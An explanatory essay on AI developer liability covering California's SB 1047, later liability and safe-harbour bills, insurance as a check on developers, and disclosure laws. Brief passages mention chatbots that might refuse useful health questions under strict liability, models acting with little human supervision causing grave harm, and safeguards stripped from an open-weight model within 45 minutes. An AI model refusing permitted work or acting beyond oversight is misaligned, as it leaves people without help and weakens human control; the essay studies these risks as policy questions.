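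The bill dealt with "critical harm," which meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The term also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, as well as other comparably grave harms. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Bad plumbing advice, or a chatbot's part in one person's suicide, would have stayed under ordinary tort law.

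Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety and security protocol. SB 1047 required the protocol to describe the developer's tests and safeguards in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. Before release, the developer would have had to test the model for dangerous abilities and keep records that let others repeat the tests. It could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance with these requirements every year.

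These duties address Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages developers from looking for risks. Under SB 1047, a developer that released a covered model without testing it would have broken the law even if nothing went wrong.

Only the state's attorney general could sue under the bill. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage, or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $200 million, the maximum would be $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. These penalties would have added little to a developer's incentive to take care. If skipping a test created a 2% chance of a $20 million penalty, the expected penalty would be $400,000, so the developer would spend no more than that on the test to avoid it. The attorney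 general could also seek damages, including punitive damages, which could be far larger.

Two clauses dealt with common ways of avoiding liability. One barred developers from using contracts to pass their liability under the bill to customers. The other let courts hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had deliberately and unreasonably structured themselves to avoid paying. That would have made it harder to use a poorly funded subsidiary to avoid liability, as some chemical companies could after the *Bestfoods* ruling.

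### Why it was not strict liability

SB 1047 used a negligence standard, though people often remember it as a strict-liability bill. Under its main duties, a developer that had taken reasonable care would have owed nothing, even if its model contributed to a catastrophe. Ball explains in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* that "reasonable care" is the traditional language of negligence. Senator Wiener wrote in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024) that he had personally rejected automatic liability for damage, licences for new models, and lawsuits by members of the public.

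The bill told courts to consider four things when judging a developer's care:

- how good its protocol was
- how faithfully it had followed the protocol
- how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models
- how rigorously it had investigated and managed the risks

The third factor could have led courts to treat developers leniently if the whole industry was careless, which is the problem Frakes and Jena found with judging doctors by common practice. But none of the four factors was conclusive, so a court could still have found that every developer was doing too little.

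In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, Weil (2024) criticised the bill for not imposing strict liability. He argued that the attorney general would struggle to prove a precaution inadequate if nobody had yet thought of a better one. He also objected to tying penalties to the cost of training, since a cheap model can be more dangerous than an expensive one.

The two sides disagreed about whether the bill created new liability. Wiener's *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024) called its liability much narrower than existing law, under which anyone a model harms can already sue its developer. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm also known as a16z, replied that existing liability was limited, because software contracts often rule out negligence claims for purely economic loss. This reply is accurate about economic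 loss but weak here, because the bill was about deaths and physical destruction, often harming people who had no contract with the developer.

Wiener was right that developers already owed a duty of care, but the bill would probably have made that duty easier to enforce. It would have let a public official sue and required developers to publish what they considered safe. The bill did not limit other lawsuits, so an injured person could also have used a developer's published protocol as evidence that it had ignored its own rules.

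### How the bill changed

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the version of March 2024, which was considerably tougher than the one that passed.

| | March 2024 | As passed in August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations, or similar expected performance | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, plus very expensive fine-tuning |
| Before training | Certify that dangerous abilities could reasonably be excluded, or adopt safeguards | Adopt safeguards and a protocol based on reasonable care |
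| False statements to the state | Perjury, a crime | No new criminal penalty |
| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing agency and a nine-member board |
| Civil penalties | No requirement of harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Deleting the model | A named remedy | Not named |

In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's co-sponsors, explains the most important change of wording. An earlier version asked developers for "reasonable assurance" that their models would not cause critical harm. The amendments replaced this with reasonable care, because models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm.

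Some amendments responded to requirements that were never in the bill. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) notes that the bill said reasonable assurance did not mean certainty, yet critics accused it of making developers guarantee safety. Developers risked jail for perjury, which requires knowingly making a false statement, but the start-up investor Y Combinator warned that they could be jailed for failing to anticipate misuse. Brookings concludes that the change from reasonable assurance to reasonable care probably made the bill less rigorous about safety but more legally certain.

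Supporters also described the bill inaccurately. On 1 July Wiener wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its duties and a catastrophe followed. But the bill allowed penalties without any harm until the August amendments removed them. Brookings overstates the effect of those amendments when it writes that the attorney general could no longer sue until harm had happened or was imminent. The final text still allowed the attorney general to seek an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) over any violation. This power was limited, because, as Calvin points out, California courts grant injunctions only against a threat of irreparable injury.

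### Anthropic's case for deterrence after harm

Anthropic had asked for the limit on penalties. In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) declined to support the bill as written and proposed replacing most enforcement before harm with deterrence after it. Developers would have to publish a safety protocol but could decide what to put in it. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only against a developer that had no protocol, failed to implement the one it had, lied about it, or posed an imminent danger of catastrophe. After a catastrophe, a developer would share liability if its protocol had fallen short of best practice in a way that materially contributed to the harm.

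Anthropic mainly argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its own leaders had spent months on its safety policy, the first in the industry, and still found many ambiguities when they applied it to a product launch. Anthropic said regulators who had never built such models could easily require the wrong things, while a developer liable for the results could use everything it knew and change its methods as it learned. Weil makes much the same argument for strict liability, but Anthropic wanted developers to pay only if their precautions had been inadequate.

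Anthropic also explained why a developer should share responsibility for a crime that somebody else commits with its model. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, courts don't blame the manufacturer, which could not have prevented it. But a developer can train a model to refuse to help. Anthropic concluded that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it. This argument ties liability to training more directly than most arguments about the bill did.

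The proposal depends heavily on what developers believe about the risk. Anthropic hoped it would appeal to people who honestly doubted that catastrophes were likely, since they could choose not to take precautions "at their own peril". But most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Suppose a $20 million precaution halves the chance of a $10 billion disaster. If the true chance is 1%, the precaution prevents $50 million of expected harm. A developer that puts the chance at 0.1% will skip it, thinking it prevents only $5 million. A regulator could have required the precaution beforehand, but liability applies after the disaster, too late to correct the developer's belief.

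A developer may also be unable to pay for the damage from a catastrophe, however much its managers worry about one. For both reasons, the threat of liability after harm is least effective against the disasters SB 1047 was meant to prevent. Brookings judged that the change Anthropic had requested significantly weakened the bill's protection of the public.

The legislature adopted many, but not all, of Anthropic's suggestions. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It particularly liked the link between a developer's liability and the quality of its protocol, because a company that only had to publish a protocol could publish a very weak one. It still worried about injunctions issued before any harm occurred and about how the state would regulate auditors. It accepted that detailed rules might make sense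 within two or three years, once the industry knew more about what worked.

### Start-ups and open-weight models

About 140 start-ups signed a Y Combinator letter against the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill*. They argued that responsibility for misuse should rest with the people who misuse a model, because its developer often can't predict every application.

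Andreessen Horowitz argued that the bill would soon cover start-ups directly. Several start-ups it had funded had raised well over $100 million, and the computing power used for new models was growing about fourfold a year. But the bill covered only models that also cost more than $100 million to train, and computing power keeps getting cheaper, so this growth would bring fewer models under the bill than the fourfold figure alone would. The firm also claimed that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model. Brookings thinks the firm misread the bill's definition of a developer, and the August amendments then made the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning permanent.

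The indirect risk to start-ups was more serious. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that start-ups could suddenly lose access to a model if a court ordered its developer to shut it down. A developer might also stop serving customers whose work seemed risky, just as DuPont stopped supplying makers of medical implants.

Open-weight models raised a harder problem. The R Street Institute's *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047* argued that the bill's liability was incompatible with how developers had shared open-source software for decades. Developers did not have to be able to shut down copies outside their control, but they still had to take reasonable care that modified copies would not cause critical harm. Brookings reports that in 2024 a determined person could strip the safeguards from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

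Calvin explains that the developer would have been liable for harm people did with those copies only if its model had materially enabled that harm. It would not have been liable for a crime that someone could have committed just as easily without the model. A jury might still have decided that releasing the weights of a very dangerous model was careless in itself.

Developers of open-weight models have fewer ways to respond to liability than companies that run models on their own servers. A filter on the developer's website doesn't affect a copy on someone else's computer. The developer would have to remove dangerous material from the training data, find a form of safety training that is hard to undo, or keep the weights private. Liability should therefore push these developers to train more carefully or withhold the weights. Withholding them is much easier, and Weil accepted that the bill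 might substantially inhibit open-source development. He thought the danger of putting such models in the wrong hands justified this.

### OpenAI's opposition and Newsom's veto

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Elon Musk joined Anthropic in cautiously supporting it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). In its letter, OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government had the expertise to deal with national security threats and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, but it did not mention liability. It also quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren's warning that companies might "simply not release models in California".

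If Lofgren was right, the bill would have changed where developers sold their models rather than how they trained them. But California is a very large market to give up, and moving a company's headquarters would not have helped. Wiener stressed that the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state. Andreessen Horowitz replied that the text contained no such condition, and expected developers to avoid the bill by leaving the state.

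In his veto message, Newsom (2024) did not mention liability either. He objected mainly that the bill chose models by their size and cost. He argued that a smaller, specialised model could be just as dangerous, while a large model would face strict standards even when it performed basic functions. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he wanted "severe consequences for bad actors" that were clear and enforceable. The veto is therefore poor evidence that California had rejected liability for AI developers. Wiener's next AI safety bill, SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, became law in 2025. It relies mainly on disclosure, as does New York's RAISE Act.

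### Protection from lawsuits in return for safety work

Some later bills proposed reducing developers' liability. California's SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, began as a very generous safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from claims if it meets stated conditions. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a March 2025 version that would have given developers civil immunity for harm from any model that a private body had certified. The attorney general would have decided which bodies could issue certificates.

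By May the immunity had become a rebuttable presumption, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A court would assume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, but an injured person could try to prove otherwise.

This change could greatly affect training. Suppose a developer already has a certificate and could spend another $20 million on safety training that would prevent $50 million of expected harm. If the certificate gave full immunity, the extra training would save the developer nothing. If it instead created a presumption in the developer's favor, and injured people could overcome that presumption half the time, the training would save the developer $25 million and be worth doing. If they could overcome it only a fifth of the time, the training would save $10 million, and the developer would not do it.

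A safe harbour can still make developers more careful if the certificate requires more than they already do. It also makes care easier to plan, because developers know what they must do to be protected. But a private certifier that depends on developers' fees has a reason to be lenient, especially if developers can choose another certifier. If the certifier is lenient, the public would lose the threat of a lawsuit and gain very little extra safety.

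The bill changed again before it passed. By July 2026 it concerned a state commission and AI safety standards, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). In August the legislature approved a version that MLex's *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks* (2026) describes as a framework for independent assessments of AI's safety risks. It became law on 9 September, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

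Illinois SB 3444, which OpenAI backed, offered a liability shield to developers that publish safety reports. How much care such a shield encourages depends on what the reports must contain and whether anyone checks them. If a developer can earn protection by describing what it already does, it has no legal reason to do more. Requiring developers to pass demanding tests as well would come closer to granting protection in return for safety.

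### Strict liability for chatbots and a federal right to sue

New Jersey's A5607, by contrast, proposed strict liability for chatbots. This is much closer to Weil's position than SB 1047 was, and it would cover the everyday injuries that bill left out. It would give developers a reason to improve even the parts of training that a court can't observe. But they could also respond as Ramakrishnan fears, by making chatbots refuse to answer useful questions about health.

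In Congress, senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, and senators from both parties pushed for AI liability again in autumn 2026. The act's product-liability approach would settle much of the argument about whether a model is a product or a service. But it would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could pass stronger protections, so developers could still face the kind of patchwork of state laws that OpenAI objected to in its letter on SB 1047.

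A different federal law could weaken liability by preempting state lawsuits, as in the *Riegel* case on medical devices. Developers would then face less legal risk for harming someone, unless Congress also created a federal right to sue. If Congress preempted only state safety regulations and left tort law alone, lawsuits would matter more, because they would be one of the few remaining constraints on developers.

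In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order in which he directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Such an order can't abolish state tort law by itself, but the possibility of preemption makes future liability harder to predict. A developer has less reason to pay for a long safety project if Congress may remove the liability before the project is finished.

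### What lobbying can prove

Companies that fight a liability bill probably expect liability to cost them money. Opposition to SB 1047 is ambiguous evidence even of that, because the bill also required audits, published protocols and the ability to shut models down, and a developer could have opposed it for any of those reasons. OpenAI's support for the Illinois shield is better evidence that it considers liability expensive, because the shield protected against liability itself.

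But a developer can expect a bill to cost it money without planning to take more care. Suppose a bill would cost each of two developers $100 million. One would spend the money on safety training, and the other on lawyers and damages. Each would save $100 million if the bill failed, so they might lobby against it in the same way. A third developer might oppose the bill because the law would force it to withdraw a profitable product.

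The letters contain conflicting predictions about how companies would respond. Anthropic expected liability to encourage more effective protocols. Andreessen Horowitz expected start-ups to hire lawyers, who would tell them to list every conceivable risk until the lists were useless. Both firms had an interest in the outcome. Andreessen Horowitz's prediction was about having to certify risks under penalty of perjury, a requirement the legislature removed two weeks later.

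Support for the bill is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic already had a safety policy similar to what the bill required, so complying would have cost it less than it would have cost a rival without one. Anthropic may have wanted the whole industry to be more careful, but it would also have benefited if competitors had to pay for precautions it was already taking. Either way, the bill would probably have changed Anthropic's training less than that of companies with weaker policies.

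The amendments a company requests reveal a little more than whether it supports a bill. Anthropic asked to remove most penalties that would apply before any harm occurred, but was willing to keep liability after a catastrophe. This fits its stated worry that regulators would require the wrong precautions. It would also suit a company that thought a catastrophe was unlikely, or knew it could never pay for all the damage.

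Wiener argued that large developers' existing testing would substantially meet the bill's requirements. If so, the bill's main effect on them would have been to stop them from cutting that testing later, when competition became fiercer. An interviewer in Semafor's *California leads in US efforts to rein in AI* suggested that companies were already limiting their models for fear of liability, and asked Wiener why the bill was necessary. He replied, "We don't exactly know what the companies are doing." Records of safety projects that developers started because of the bill, or cancelled after the veto, would be much better evidence than their letters to politicians.

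## Insurance as a check on developers

When a company owes damages, its insurer often pays them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites an estimate that liability insurers make about 90% of all payments to tort victims. The effect of liability on a developer therefore depends partly on its insurance.

Moral hazard can make an insured company less careful. But because the insurer has its own money at stake, it has a reason to find out how dangerous the company's product is, to charge more for a dangerous one, and to refuse cover to a company that won't improve. Which effect is stronger depends largely on how well the insurer can tell careful companies from careless ones.

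### How premiums affect care

Suppose a medical chatbot has a 2% chance each year of causing $100 million of harm, and its developer can halve that chance by spending $500,000 a year on safety training. The training prevents $1 million of expected harm a year, so it is worth doing. The table shows what two developers would pay on average, ignoring the insurer's own costs and profit. A flat premium is the same for every developer, while a risk-based premium falls if the developer does the training.

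| Developer's assets | Insurance | Yearly cost without the training | Yearly cost with the training | Does the developer do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | None | $2 million | $1.5 million | Yes |
| $500 million | Full cover, flat premium | $2 million | $2.5 million | No |
| $500 million | Full cover, risk-based premium | $2 million | $1.5 million | Yes |
| $20 million | None | $0.4 million | $0.7 million | No |
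| $20 million | Full cover, flat premium | $2 million | $2.5 million | No |
| $20 million | Full cover, risk-based premium | $2 million | $1.5 million | Yes |

A flat premium removes the incentive that liability gave the richer developer, and a risk-based premium restores it. A risk-based premium also gives the judgment-proof start-up an incentive that liability alone did not. But the start-up would buy this policy only if required to, because staying uninsured costs it only $0.4 million a year.

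The insurer also has to know whether the developer has done the training. If it can recognise only 40% of the improvement, it will cut the premium by $400,000, and even the richer developer will skip the training. The insurer can partly solve this problem with a deductible, which makes the developer pay the first part of any loss. With a $20 million deductible, the training saves the richer developer $200,000 in expected losses and $320,000 in premium, just enough to cover its cost.

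An insurer can reward hidden work on training data with a lower premium only if it can see that work. It has an advantage over a court because it can demand access before an accident and refuse cover if the developer says no.

### Insurers as private regulators

Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers already do much of what regulators do. According to Trout, they describe how insurers inspect customers, require safety practices, coach companies and refuse to pay customers who break a policy's terms. American car insurers tested how well cars protected people in crashes long before the government did, and lobbied for compulsory airbags.

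Insurers have reason to reduce risks, even though those risks create demand for insurance. Once an insurer has sold a policy, every accident it prevents saves it money. Safer customers also let it charge less than its competitors.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied sceptically in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). According to Trout, they argue that an insurer that pays to make a customer safer may lose that customer to a rival, which can offer a lower price because the risk has fallen. Insurers competing for business may also charge dangerous customers too little. A liability insurer can save money without preventing any harm by helping a customer win in court, for example through box-ticking or hiding information.

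Both sides accept that insurers sometimes reduce harm. Abraham and Schwarcz agree that specialised insurers can be effective, so the two sides disagree mainly about how often the conditions for this exist.

### Trout's account of when insurance works

Trout tries to identify those conditions and apply them to frontier AI. Insurers can improve on liability alone only if something is already making companies too careless and insurers reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an AI insurer, which did not fund the research.

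The analysis finds little room for improvement in common accidents that harm a developer's own customers, because the risk of losing those customers already encourages care. Rare catastrophes that harm outsiders are different, and Trout gives several reasons to expect too little care:

- Developers are racing for market share, and preventing a rare disaster wins them few customers.
- Much safety research also helps competitors.
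- One company's disaster could turn the public against the whole industry.
- The company that releases a dangerous model first may be the one that most underestimates the danger.

A single insurer could help with the research problem. In the earlier example, no developer would pay $200 million for a training method that saved it only $60 million. An insurer that fully covered all five developers would save $300 million in claims, so it could pay for the research.

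The judgment-proof problem turned out to matter less than Trout had expected. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. The largest technology companies could pay that much themselves, though in 2025 many AI start-ups could not. Anthropic has since grown too large to be counted among those start-ups.

People in the insurance industry told Trout that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies above about $100 million. Mutuals, which are insurers owned by their customers, have the best record of preventing losses. Insurers also need stable law, but courts are still deciding whether an AI model is a product.

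Trout argues that strict liability makes insurers more useful. Suppose one insurer covers every developer under a negligence rule, and courts judge care by what the industry usually does. If the insurer pays for better training methods, courts may start to expect them, and developers that don't use them will lose more cases. The insurer would then have a reason to bring the worst developers up to the usual standard but not to raise the standard itself. Under strict liability, better methods save the insurer money whatever the standard is.

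Trout's argument is mostly theoretical. The evidence that developers neglect catastrophic risks is mainly news stories about rushed safety tests and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority. Neither the stories nor the survey shows that an insurer would handle these risks better.

### Michigan's underground fuel tanks

The clearest evidence that premiums affect care comes from petrol stations. From the late 1980s, American owners of underground fuel tanks had to show that they could pay for leaks. Many states set up funds that covered owners for a small fee, typically $100 per tank each year, however old or leak-prone the tank was. Fuel taxes paid for most of the funds' remaining costs.

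By the mid-1990s, the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax to rescue its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, so tank owners there had to buy private insurance from July 1995. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compares the two states after these changes. In 1997, private insurers charged $825 to $1,350 a year for a modern three-tank system. For a bare steel system from 1975, two insurers charged $3,800 and $5,610, and a third refused to cover it.

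| State | Insurance after mid-1995 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1990–94 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1996–2003 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private, with risk-based premiums | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | State fund, with a flat fee | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | State fund, with a flat fee | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because new federal standards were forcing owners to replace or improve old tanks. But Michigan's leak rate fell more than Illinois's, and it had about 3,200 fewer leaks over eight years than if the two rates had fallen equally. At $125,000 a leak, that saved about $400 million in cleanup costs. Michigan did not close more sites overall than Illinois, so Yin and colleagues attribute the difference to owners replacing or closing their most leak-prone tanks sooner.

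Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve, although its rate also fell more in percentage terms. Owners with private insurance also had more reason to hide a leak, since one insurer raised premiums by 10% to 20% after a leak. The researchers doubt that hiding explains much, because inspectors would probably have found hidden leaks and the fine for not reporting one was $11,000 a day.

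Trout overstates this study's findings by citing it as evidence that insurance reduces harm from catastrophic pollution. A typical leak cost far less than the $100 million that Trout uses to define a catastrophe. The study shows that risk-based premiums work better than flat fees, as in the chatbot example. But because Michigan's owners had moved from one kind of insurance to another, it does not show that insured owners were more careful than uninsured owners facing full liability.

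The tanks were also easy to assess. An insurer could set a sensible price from a tank's age, material and number of walls. Insurers have no comparable short list of facts for estimating how likely an AI model is to give dangerous medical advice.

### Why cyber insurers had little influence

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches, is probably a closer comparison. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) concludes that cyber insurance did little to make companies more secure.

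Insurers lacked data on cyberattacks because companies didn't have to report most of them and often kept them secret. Attackers also changed their methods, which made old data less useful. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, and many customers' premiums doubled or tripled.

Insurers also struggled to assess individual companies. They usually relied on long questionnaires that missed important technical details. A company might truthfully report that it used encryption, for example, without revealing how well the encryption was set up. Customers also resisted closer inspection. Most premiums therefore depended on a company's revenue or industry, so better security seldom earned a discount. Even after an attack, the lawyers insurers provided sometimes didn't want investigators to record which safeguards had been in place, in case the record helped someone sue.

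Schwarcz and Wolff expect similar problems with AI, except where accidents are frequent and visible, as with self-driving cars. People may never learn that a hacker used a particular model to write an attack. Insurers also don't know which safety measures work best, so they may demand the wrong ones.

Trout replies that insurers don't have to rely on price. Some cyber insurers refuse to cover companies that don't use multi-factor authentication, which adds an extra check at login. An AI insurer could similarly require protection against particular attacks. A premium based on a developer's size would also make releasing models more expensive, even if it did not reward careful training.

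Trout also points out that cyber insurers have generally priced catastrophes well enough to stay profitable. In 2017, despite two very large attacks, they paid out only about 32% of their premiums in claims. But profits are poor evidence of better security, because an insurer can make money from careless customers if it charges them enough.

### Nuclear power's pooled insurance

The United States combined compulsory insurance with unusual liability rules for nuclear power. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends a similar arrangement for AI catastrophes. Liability would be strict, only the developer would be liable, and the law would cap the total at an amount well above what the developer could otherwise pay. With a cap and a single liable company, insurers can calculate their maximum loss.

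Owners of American nuclear plants buy their compulsory liability cover from American Nuclear Insurers, which pools money from several insurance companies and has no competitors for this cover. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and bases premiums partly on what the inspectors find. Plant owners also formed a mutual insurer to cover some of their other losses. To buy its insurance, they have to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects and grades plants. When one plant owner did not act on the institute's warnings, the institute passed them to the company's board and the federal regulator, which helped force out the chief executive.

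Nuclear insurers had the kind of influence that cyber insurers lacked, but it is hard to say how much of the safety improvement came from insurance. A federal regulator could also shut down a dangerous plant, and every owner feared another accident like the one at Three Mile Island in 1979. American Nuclear Insurers already covered plants before that accident and did not prevent it. The owners created their mutual and the inspection institute only afterwards.

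Inspecting a developer would also differ from inspecting a power station, because a reactor stays much the same for decades while a developer may release several models in a year. An insurer would need to review each model before release, or at least check how the developer trains and tests them.

### AI insurance in late 2026

Few older insurance policies mention AI, but according to Trout, brokers in 2025 still expected ordinary business policies to cover most of the AI accidents seen so far. Insurers call this "silent" cover. It gives companies little reason to be careful with AI, because an insurer that has not considered the risk cannot reward them for reducing it.

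That cover is now shrinking. In July 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported that insurers seemed to be preparing to exclude AI. By November, the exclusions were spreading through general liability policies, which cover injuries and property damage, and errors and omissions policies, which cover faulty professional work. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) warns that most clients haven't checked. Insurers still have no common approach. Many policies don't mention AI, which could lead to disputed claims, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the new exclusions too.

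An exclusion can make a company more careful because the company has to bear the loss again, but only if the company knows about the exclusion. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risk to insurers, says that most companies have not bought AI insurance and that many have lost cover without noticing (Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don’t Know They’ve Lost Cover*). Kenneally has an interest in stressing the problem, but if the claim is right, many deployers are uninsured without taking the extra care that being uninsured should encourage.

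A deployer that does notice may ask the model's developer to cover the loss instead, as Anthropic does for some customers. That moves the cost back to the company that trains the model.

Specialist policies are also available, according to Trout, from start-ups such as Armilla AI, Testudo and AIUC and from the large established companies Chubb and Munich Re. AIUC offers a safety standard for AI agents alongside its insurance. An insurer that covers only agents meeting such a standard has a reason to audit them first. In 2025, however, specialist policies covered only small and medium-sized accidents involving customers. And an audit of a travel agency's chatbot may lead the agency to add a filter without changing the underlying model.

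Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, worries that a lack of insurance will hold AI back and wants the government to help build the insurance market. More insurance could help companies adopt AI, but it makes them more careful only if insurers price or inspect the risk well.

The largest companies mostly insure themselves. Trout expects Google and Microsoft to use captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. A captive creates little moral hazard, since the parent still bears the loss, but it provides no independent assessment of safety. Outside insurance for catastrophes hardly exists. Trout writes that existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and that they cap the payment for any single claim.

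Anthropic also reports rising costs for directors' and officers' insurance, according to Insurance Business. This insurance covers some claims made against a company's managers personally, so it could weaken the effect of lawsuits like Florida's against Sam Altman. Trout cites research that found these insurers often do little to prevent misconduct by managers.

### What compulsory insurance would add

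Unlike liability, compulsory insurance makes a small company pay every year for the risk of a disaster that it could never pay for itself. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) makes this argument about fuel tanks, since small firms can escape fines by going bankrupt. The Texas drilling bonds worked in a similar way.

Trout opposes a broad requirement for AI companies to carry moderate amounts of insurance, such as $100 million each, because insurers would compete on price, wait to learn about the risks from claims, and exclude catastrophes if they could. The largest developers would use their own insurance subsidiaries.

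Trout would require only the few leading developers to insure themselves against named catastrophes, with each carrying at least about $2 billion in coverage. They could not use insurers they own (captives), and insurers could not exclude disasters such as attacks on infrastructure. Insurers told Trout that they might cover a few hundred million dollars at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the maximum payment, so a $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. Trout expects them to refuse to cover more than about $500 million. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, and threaten to make insurance companies create a pool if the developers did not.

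Even $2 billion of cover would have a limited effect through price. The earlier $50 million test cuts the chance of a $10 billion accident from 2% to 1%. If a rich developer wrongly believed that both chances were ten times smaller, it would expect the test to save it only $10 million without insurance. With the cover, an insurer that knew the true risk would offer a $20 million discount for running the test, and the developer would expect to save another $8 million on the uninsured part of the loss. The total, $28 million, is still less than the test costs.

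An insurer could require a test by refusing to cover developers who don't run it. Liability alone gives nobody the power to set such conditions before anyone is hurt. Compulsory insurance would therefore affect the richest developers mainly by letting insurers set them, including conditions on training.

The insurer could also use the power badly. Developers that owned a mutual might set easy conditions for themselves or difficult ones for new competitors. Trout would require the insurer to have a high financial rating so that it could resist pressure to charge too little. This requirement would protect its ability to pay claims, but not necessarily its judgment about AI. Insurers failed to foresee the 11 September 2001 attacks or the long business closures during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Trout accepts that they price risks well only after recognising them. Trout would therefore also have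 them search systematically for new dangers, perhaps with the government.

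## Disclosure as an incentive for safety

An insurer may learn a lot about how a developer trains its models, but it has little reason to tell anyone else. Disclosure laws make developers publish some of this information or send it to a regulator. Publishing a test result makes a model safer only if the people who read it can reward the developer for a good result or penalize it for a bad one.

Disclosure helps a hospital choose a safer model and an investor decide to sell shares in a company whose tests look careless. Engineers can compare what their employer promised with what they see at work, and rivals can copy a method that works. Regulators learn which companies to investigate. An injured person gets evidence for a lawsuit, such as a developer's public promise to run a test it then skipped.

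### Why developers keep quiet about weaknesses

In theory, companies should publish most of this without a law. Suppose four medical chatbots give dangerous answers to 2%, 4%, 8% and 18% of difficult questions, and only their developers know which is which. A customer who sees no figures will expect the average, 8%, so the two best developers gain by publishing theirs. Customers then expect 13% from the two that stay silent, which gives the developer at 8% a reason to publish too. Only the worst developer stays silent, and customers can guess that its chatbot is the most dangerous.

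*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) points out that disclosure works as an incentive only if customers can verify the figures and publishing them costs nothing. AI companies can choose the tests on which their models do well and say little about the rest.

They also ran an experiment on how people use such information. Participants could do a task themselves, such as spotting a fake hotel review, or hand it to one of ten AI systems, some of them bad. When participants could see each system's accuracy, they avoided bad systems often enough to offset a doubling in their number. But even participants who saw all the relevant information handed over only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and lost about 20% of their potential earnings. One clear number may therefore help customers more than a long safety report. However, the quality of the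 systems was fixed, so the experiment doesn't show whether developers would respond to disclosure by improving them.

### What the largest developers must disclose

California's SB 53 is in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
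|---|---|---|---|
| What developers publish | A safety framework, and a summary of catastrophic risks for each new model | The same, with the framework in more detail | Summaries of their framework and model reports, where this helps to reduce risk |
| What they send only to an authority | Incident reports; summaries of risks from models they use internally | The same | The full framework and model reports; incident reports |
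| Time limit for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who checks | The attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services | The attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Maximum fine for a false statement | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

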